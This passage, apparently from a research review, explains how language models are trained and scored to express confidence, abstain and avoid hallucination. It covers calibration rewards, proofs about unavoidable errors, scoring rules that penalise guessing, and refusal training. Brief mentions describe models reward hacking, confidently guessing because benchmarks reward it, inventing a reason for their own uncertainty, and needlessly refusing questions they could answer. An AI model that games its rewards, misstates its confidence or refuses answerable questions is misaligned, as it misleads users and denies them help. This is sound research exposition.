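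The researchers observed this on an artificial task in which the model saw at most five draws and had to predict the next one from five options. The model gave an invalid answer almost every time when trained with the logarithmic score, but was right 34.4% of the time with the Brier score. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse and was right 59.5% of the time. Band and colleagues can use a logarithm safely because their reward depends on the probability given to the correct answer, so a paragraph containing only wrong answers scores very badly. *UCPO*, a paper on reinforcement learning with uncertainty rewards, also reports reward hacking and overconfidence in existing methods, and proposes processing confident and uncertain responses separately in training.

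For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with only one and a third with neither. The model therefore practiced judging whether its evidence was sufficient, which is also what a system with retrieval has to do. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, first on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and then averaged over six tests on which it had not trained:

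| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration on HotpotQA became almost perfect with little or no loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one, and accuracy was about 73% with both. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B, where the error on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.38. The improvement on the newer Qwen3-8B was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23.

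The new reward improved calibration more than the instruction to analyze uncertainty did. Instructing the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 even when instructed to skip the analysis.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

An average over six tests can hide large errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, Damani and colleagues' model was right only 12% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it was right 91% of the time and had an error of 0.30. At such extreme accuracies, nearly all of the error is probably overconfidence on the first test and underconfidence on the second. That would put the average stated confidence at about 46% and 61%, a gap of only about 15 percentage points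 between tests on which accuracy differed by 79.

The model trained only for correctness had a much lower calibration error on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, because it stated high confidence in every answer and happened to get nearly all of them right. Its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on this test. When one right answer was paired with one wrong answer, the model trained with the new reward gave the right one higher confidence 73% of the time.

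One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, and the model with the new reward named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25%. The second answer is less misleading, but 25% is still high for a name with nothing to support it. In its analysis, the second model also hallucinated a reason for its uncertainty, writing that the society's website did not give the winner, although it had not looked at the website.

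Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar subjects is "often high in an absolute sense". When they sampled several answers to the same question, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but often to more than 1 on other datasets. They expect longer training on more varied questions to help, which is plausible because they trained each model on a single kind of question, but they did not test this.

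Training a separate model to predict whether the answers were right did not solve the problem either. One such classifier had a calibration error of only 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.42 on CommonsenseQA, which suggests it tended to rate answers to unfamiliar questions as unlikely to be right.

All three methods also depend on questions with known answers. The answer key can teach a model to lower its confidence in a popular myth that it has seen thousands of times. But the model learns to predict what the grader will accept. In one HotpotQA example, a model gave the actor Jacques Sernas's nationality as "French" with 40% confidence. The key has "Lithuanian-born French", and the grader required an exact match, so a perfectly trained model would have stated low confidence in an answer that most people would call at least partly right. Forecasts and open scientific questions have no answer key yet,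 so developers have to hope that calibration learned on other questions carries over.

### Hedging in newer models

Much of the research from 2026 is about whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this match faithful calibration and distinguishes it from calibration against the facts. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all twenty attempts and states it firmly, it is faithfully calibrated but would still mislead a reader.

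Researchers estimate a model's own confidence by sampling several responses and checking how often they conflict. They then compare that estimate with how confident the wording sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes using a second language model to rate the wording, guided by examples from studies of how people interpret hedges. On the usual score, a perfect match would get 1. The score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that never hedged would get about 0.5.

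According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their everyday wording indicates little about how consistent their answers are. This supports the view that models have a signal that their wording doesn't reflect, although consistency is only a rough guide to truth.

Models do better when a prompt asks them to state their confidence as a number. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that emphasizes little-known facts. When answering normally, the model was wrong on about 53% of the questions it attempted, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.17. The error fell to 0.10 when the prompt also offered one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and listed principles such as not making assumptions without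 evidence. Developers can therefore get part of the benefit from a prompt, without retraining. The remaining error is about three times that of Damani and colleagues' much smaller model on the subject it was trained on, though the tests are different.

### One answer, many claims

Suppose a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. Ending the biography with "90% confident" would make the whole biography sound too reliable, but "35% confident" would make each claim sound doubtful, and readers couldn't tell from either number which claims to check.

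Band and colleagues' method attaches confidence to individual claims. Their model had never trained on biographies, yet its calibration error for claims in biographies was less than half that of the comparison model. The error was still large, at 0.266.

Some of the gain in accuracy came from vagueness. Band and colleagues attribute their models' higher accuracy on biographies to less precise claims, which are more often true. For example, the comparison model's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gave a birth year and dated several career moves, while the model with confidence training gave no dates. A fair test would therefore also measure how much useful information an answer contains.

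### Do readers use the confidence?

Stated confidence helps only if it changes what someone does. For example, a doctor can treat a patient immediately for the condition a model suggests, or first order a test that settles the question. The test carries a loss of 10 units, and the wrong treatment a loss of 50. If the model's stated confidence is 95%, treating immediately has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the doctor skips the test. If the real chance is 60%, the expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the doctor should have ordered the test, and the false 95% can do more harm than giving no number.

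Band and colleagues' experiment with crowdworkers shows that people can turn a model's stated confidence into good forecasts. The crowdworkers' calibration error was 0.116, close to the 0.108 of the simulated readers. But the researchers told the crowdworkers to rely on the text and ignore what they already knew about the answer. Someone in a hurry might read "I estimate a 60% chance that it is A" and remember only "A". If every reader had done that, the calibration error would have been about 0.40, the same as for the model that never hedged.

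People may also disagree about what verbal hedges such as "fairly confident" mean. Band and colleagues note that many of their model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. They suggest that developers could adapt the wording to particular groups of users.

Software can also use a model's stated confidence before a reader sees the answer. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and counted each answer as a vote, weighted by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. A developer could also have the system search again or withhold the answer when confidence is low, and neither depends on the reader noticing a hedge.

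## The argument that scoring rewards guessing

A model that can tell when it is guessing may still guess, because most tests give it a better score for doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in April 2026, seven months after the preprint in which they described the three wrong birthdays. They also show mathematically that pretraining leads a model to produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this.

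### Turning a text generator into a classifier

The proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. It uses a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the model was trained on, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A researcher classifies each statement using the probability the model assigns to its text, without needing a reply from the model. The statement is classified as valid if that probability is above 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods.

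This classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model writes falsehoods. If a falsehood is above the cutoff, its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test, because falsehoods make up only half of the test. If a valid statement is below the cutoff, the model gives it too little probability. When the model's text is calibrated, the total probability below the cutoff must match the share of real text there, so whatever the valid statements don't receive must go to falsehoods.

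Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The terms are:

- err, the probability that a text the model generates is false
- err_iiv, the classifier's error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid")
- |V| and |E|, the numbers of plausible valid statements and plausible errors
- δ, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does

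Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. One of the 365 possible dates is valid and 364 are errors, so the cutoff is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, for an error rate of 50%. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. By the inequality, the model's rate of false birthdays is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The real rate, 364/365, is almost identical.

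### Why the result concerns pretrained models

If the same model always replied "I don't know", it would never state a false birthday. The inequality would still hold because δ would be 1. Assuming that the real text always gives a date, all of the model's output would be above the cutoff and none of the real text would be. A model can therefore avoid errors on facts it cannot learn only by giving up calibration of text.

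Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make δ small, because they show that whenever δ is not zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its pretraining score. For example, suppose texts above the cutoff make up 60% of a model's output but only 50% of real text. Lowering all their probabilities by a small common factor, and raising the rest to compensate, would improve the score. Post-training doesn't have to keep δ small, so the theorem doesn't show that a finished chatbot must hallucinate.

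Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination, however. A model that always answered "3 July" would also have a δ of about 1 and would nearly always be wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that the property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework is "innovation", meaning that the model gives some probability to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model has to innovate if enough facts are missing from its data, but any model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

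Das and Srivastava's result assumes that all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for a sum that a model has never seen but can calculate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, which follow from rules.

### Why facts that appear once predict errors

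For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the training data alone. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. If she removes one sighting at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't include that species. So the chance that her next bird will be a new species is also about 20%. In the same way, the share of birthdays that appear only once indicates what share of questions will be about people whose birthdays don't appear at all.

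The predicted errors are on these missing birthdays. The proof holds even if the model perfectly remembers every birthday in its data, including those that appeared once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains that the model's output cannot depend on answers that were not in its data, so those answers can be treated as if they were chosen at random after training. On average, the classifier is then wrong half the time on the missing facts, and doubling its error rate gives the full share of missing facts.

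The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 18.9%. With a million examples it is 7.7%, because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of what is missing. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses the others at random.

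The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the answers follow no pattern. If many people named Noel were born in December, a model could do slightly better than the theorem allows.

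A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Academic papers usually appear in several places, such as reference lists and their authors' websites, yet invented references are a well-known form of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can also be too limited for its task. One that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time.

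In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the earlier version of the bound. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, their simulations showed that varying the number of new facts in the training data changed hallucination as the theory predicts. The effect's strength varied considerably with the model and the data, so the bound predicts exact rates poorly. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by making a model less calibrated, so that it put more probability on facts it had learned well.

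### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) tried to prove something stronger in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. They used a method called diagonalization. They numbered all possible language models and all possible questions, then defined the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the right answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

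The proof works by choosing right answers that contradict the models, so it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about birthdays or court cases. Xu and colleagues also identify real tasks that are too long for existing models. One is to list every string of n characters from a two-character alphabet, which for n = 50 means more than a quadrillion strings.

In Xu and colleagues' setting, each question has exactly one correct output, so even an abstention normally counts as a hallucination. They accept, though, that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets extra information from a database or search engine.

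Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample in their preprint to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only arithmetic problems and the questions in its database, and said "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training.

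Even a model that never abstains can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely be wrong. Suppose a model answers every question of up to 1,000 words correctly and every longer one incorrectly. If only one question in a million is longer than that, the model's error rate is one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, given some knowledge of how long the questions will be. This doesn't contradict the bound for arbitrary facts, because with enough data few of the facts that people ask about would be missing. But more text wouldn't help with birthdays that no document records.

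Abstaining makes a program less useful, and the program in the counterexample is useless for most questions. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that some abstention is unavoidable in mathematics if a program is to avoid errors. Consider a program that replies "yes", "no" or "abstain" when asked whether a statement follows from the axioms of a theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If it never gives a wrong answer, it must abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or refute. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura notes that the result concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

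*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a weaker result than its title suggests. Its theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a model that combines predictions from several internal components must be more confident than those components justify. This overconfidence can occur even when the answer is correct, and the paper states that the theorem does not prove that any output must be false.

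### When guessing costs nothing

Models can therefore avoid many hallucinations by abstaining. But under the usual scoring, an answer with any chance of being right, even one in a million, has a higher expected score than an abstention.

To find out how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The benchmarks included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

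Tests can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L.

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0, then a model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average by answering. This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60%, it loses an average of 0.6 points, so abstaining is better. A random guess at a birthday would lose an average of almost 3 points. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

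A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and t = L/(1 + L) points for an abstention. If the penalty L is 3, an abstention would earn 0.75 points.

One could also average this second kind of score over every threshold from 0 to 1. If a model states a confidence of q and answers whenever q is above the threshold, its average score is (1 + R)/2. Here R = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues used R as the reward to train models to state their confidence. For a right answer with a stated confidence of 60%, R is 0.84 and the average score is 0.92. Testing a model at many thresholds therefore gives it the same incentive as scoring its stated confidence.

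### Telling the model how errors count

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. If the penalty isn't stated, a model can't choose the best confidence threshold for answering, so neither frequent guessing nor frequent abstaining will score well on every test. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They want developers to add it to the main benchmarks because separate hallucination tests get less attention.

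Results from two small OpenAI models show how much the instruction matters. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini normally got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini, which seldom abstains, got 20.6% right. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Of the additional questions it attempted, it got only about 9% right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer before, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

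The main experiment used the same questions to test whether different scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise, it abstained.

When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average score without the check and the second is the score with it:

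| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

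The score with no penalty is accuracy, and the score with a penalty of 1 is accuracy minus the error rate, so the difference between the first two columns of scores is the error rate. Without a stated rule, the check lowered Gemini's right answers from 71% to 61% and its wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. Most users would probably welcome that change, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

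With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at both settings. The gains with no penalty were only 0.01 or 0.02, but they show that a developer could use the two answers to reduce errors when errors are penalized without losing accuracy when there is no penalty. They don't show that abstaining leaves accuracy unchanged, because they came from choosing between the two answers.

Stating a penalty of 1 also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models didn't adjust enough to larger penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right. The check raised the scores at these penalties too. Applying a penalty of 3 to Gemini's answers from the version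 without a stated rule gives a score of about −0.13 without the check and 0.34 with it.

Kalai and colleagues used the models' default settings and did not intend the experiment as a controlled comparison between models. There is also some doubt about which OpenAI model they used, because the paper lists GPT-5 but the guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2.

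### Are benchmarks really the cause?

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favor, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores caused the models to hallucinate. None of the models were retrained. To test the causal claim, researchers could train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare how often the copies guess, as some work on refusal training does.

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for hallucination, that the model cannot retrieve a fact and that it is rewarded for not abstaining, but they do not separate them empirically. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response to each would be different. The paper presents this as a complement to the theory,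 not a correction.

OpenAI, which has employed three of the four researchers, released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. This also suggests that accuracy scores don't fully determine what developers do. Benchmarks may slow the adoption of more cautious models without preventing it.

Users may reward guessing as well. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an answer of "I don't know". If developers train models on such preferences, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

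Stated scoring rules also have a practical weakness, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a model could learn to abstain when a test includes a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstained also leaves out useful hedged answers, such as "sometime in autumn" for Kalai's birthday.

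### Have the benchmarks changed?

There are few signs so far that major benchmarks have adopted the proposal. The *Nature* paper still describes accuracy as the dominant measure, although its review of leaderboards dates from June 2025. It cites Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which used accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, though the test's designers did not intend this.

Some developers have begun to report errors separately. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They consider this arguably better than plain accuracy, but the scoring sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but a model can be perfectly calibrated and still get every answer wrong. Neither measure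 tests whether a model becomes more cautious when the penalty for a mistake is larger.

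## Training models to decline, and what it has achieved

Kalai and colleagues want tests to stop rewarding guesses. Refusal training also discourages guessing, but does so by teaching the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it would probably get wrong. In experiments on small models, this usually reduces wrong answers, but the models also refuse questions they could have answered. Some leading commercial models now abstain much more often than their predecessors, although it is unclear how much of the change comes from refusal training.

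### From wrong answers to "I don't know"

The method goes back to R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the version that later researchers commonly use, developers ask a model thousands of questions with known answers. They keep the correct answer as the training target for each question the model gets right, and replace it with "I don't know" for each one it gets wrong. They then fine-tune the model on the edited set.

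Suppose a model gets 6,000 of 10,000 trivia questions right, and developers relabel the other 4,000 with "I don't know." Memorizing those 4,000 questions would be of little use, so developers hope the model will connect "I don't know" with something the questions share, such as an internal sign that a name is unfamiliar, and then abstain on new questions that share it. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying hypothesis that models encode signals correlated with factual uncertainty. A model without such signals could learn only that "I don't know" is a common answer.

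The labels are crude. A model with no medical knowledge will get about a quarter of four-option medical questions right by luck, and the method labels those guesses as knowledge. If a model answers a question correctly six times in ten, the question's label depends on which answer was sampled. The labels also don't reflect how harmful a mistake would be, so nobody chooses how confident the model should be before it answers.

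### Rewarding an abstention

Reinforcement learning lets developers make that choice. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward r for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering pays when

p > (1 + r)/2.

This threshold is 25% for an abstention reward of −0.5, 50% for a reward of 0, and 65% for a reward of 0.3.

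The researchers trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B from IBM and Qwen-3-4B, on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options, to which they added "I don't know", and the prompt told the model to choose that option unless it was certain. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance. Each cell gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained:

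| Training | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None, four options | 46.8 / 53.2 / – | 67.5 / 32.5 / – |
| None, "I don't know" added | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| Abstention reward −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| Abstention reward −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| Abstention reward 0 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| Abstention reward 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

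With a reward of −0.5, neither model ever abstained. The formula predicts this, because even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on everything and earned an average of 0.3. It would have averaged slightly more, 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3 ≈ 0.32, if it had behaved as it did after training with a reward of 0. Such a small difference is a weak training signal for moving a model away from abstaining on everything.

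Qwen kept answering, but compared with the untrained model that had the extra option, it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the version trained with a reward of 0.3 scores 37.7 per hundred questions and the untrained model scores 38.1. With a three-point penalty, the scores are 17.1 and −16.5. Training therefore improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is even slightly larger than the gain from a right one.

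Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of mathematics problems without answer options, so there were almost no abstentions for reinforcement learning to reward. After training, it abstained on none, though its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this by fine-tuning the model to abstain before reinforcement learning began. One version used "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the training questions, and another used it for the questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. The random labels worked better on mathematics. With them, the model got 35% of questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. With the R-Tuning labels, it got 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong, and abstained on 44.4%. The researchers think there were too many R-Tuning labels, since the model answered "I don't know" about 60% of the time after that fine-tuning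 and never recovered.

Even the better version was worse than reinforcement learning alone unless a wrong answer was penalized about four times as much as a right answer was rewarded. Getting better at mathematics had reduced errors without any abstention. A model that abstains more often also doesn't necessarily abstain on the questions it would get wrong. After fine-tuning on random labels and training with a reward of −0.25, Granite abstained on 21% of the medical questions. It was right on 49% of those it attempted, barely more than the untrained model's 48%.

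### Training a model to check its own answer

Altinisik and colleagues wanted models to have a better reason for abstaining than a resemblance to past mistakes. Their method, VeriFY, trains a model to approach a question from another direction and see whether its answer changes. Each training example goes through five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a related question, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something that the first answer implies.
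3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with an answer, and if they don't, it ends with "I don't know".

Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write the whole sequence by itself. The fine-tuned model needs no second model to answer a question, but it has to generate more text.

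These examples contain many false statements, and ordinary fine-tuning would make the model more likely to repeat them. If a model first dates a library's opening to 1911 and later to 1920, for example, training on the full sequence would reinforce both wrong dates. The researchers therefore left wrong answers out of the training score but kept them in the text. The model still learned to abstain when the answers conflicted.

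They used questions from TriviaQA to train eight models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. For comparison, they also tested knowledge probing, a form of refusal training that relabels a model's wrong answers, and self-consistency, which samples several answers from an untrained model and abstains if they disagree. The table gives percentages of all questions for two of the models. An abstention counts as needless if the untrained model had answered that question correctly:

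| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Needless abstentions | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-consistency | 14.8 | 1.7 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, VeriFY | 50.0 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 28.0 |

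Before training, Gemma-2-9B answered 77.0% of the questions correctly and 22.0% incorrectly, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 55.5% correctly and 40.5% incorrectly. Knowledge probing made Qwen2.5-3B refuse about two in five of the questions it had answered correctly. Across the eight models, VeriFY cut wrong answers by 32% to 70% and lowered the share of right answers by 1 to 6 percentage points. Knowledge probing usually cut wrong answers further, but it lowered the share of right answers by 9 to 22 points.

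Knowledge probing, the more cautious method, can still be the better choice. On Gemma-2-9B, it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.6 times the reward for a right one. VeriFY's advantage over self-consistency is also small on this model, but it is large on Qwen2.5-3B, probably because small models are often bad at judging whether their own answers agree, as Altinisik and colleagues observed. Much of the smaller models' improvement may have come from learning to make that comparison.

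Results were weaker on unfamiliar questions. VeriFY training raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions it attempted from 44% to 56%. Knowledge probing raised it to 65%, but the resulting model answered only 42% of the questions it evidently knew, compared with 81% for VeriFY.

Training examples also didn't transfer well between model families. When the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on sequences from Qwen2.5-7B, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions. When they used sequences from Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model in the same family, it abstained on 16.8%. The researchers suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently. A simpler possibility is that models from different families lack different facts, so Qwen models often abstain on questions that Gemma models can answer.

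A consistency check cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats every time, such as a popular myth. The researchers removed such cases from the training data, keeping a wrong first answer only if the later answer disagreed with it. Training therefore taught the models to notice errors that change between answers but gave them no practice with errors that they repeat.

### What the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures

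Much of the evidence on commercial models comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes those that are too easy or ambiguous. The models have no search tool and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

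Another language model sorts the responses into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. The hallucination rate is then

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

This formula leaves out right answers, so a rate of 70% means that the model gave a wrong answer in 70% of the cases where it didn't give the right one. It doesn't mean that 70% of all its answers were false. The company also reports a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

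Two models on the November 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had nearly the same net score but behaved very differently:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 2.2% | 49.5% | 4.3% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave 20 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Argon, but also 20 more wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, Claude would score about 2 and Gemini about 42. Gemini is the better choice for someone who has to act on the answers without checking them, though someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Claude.

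A model can also do well on both measures. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

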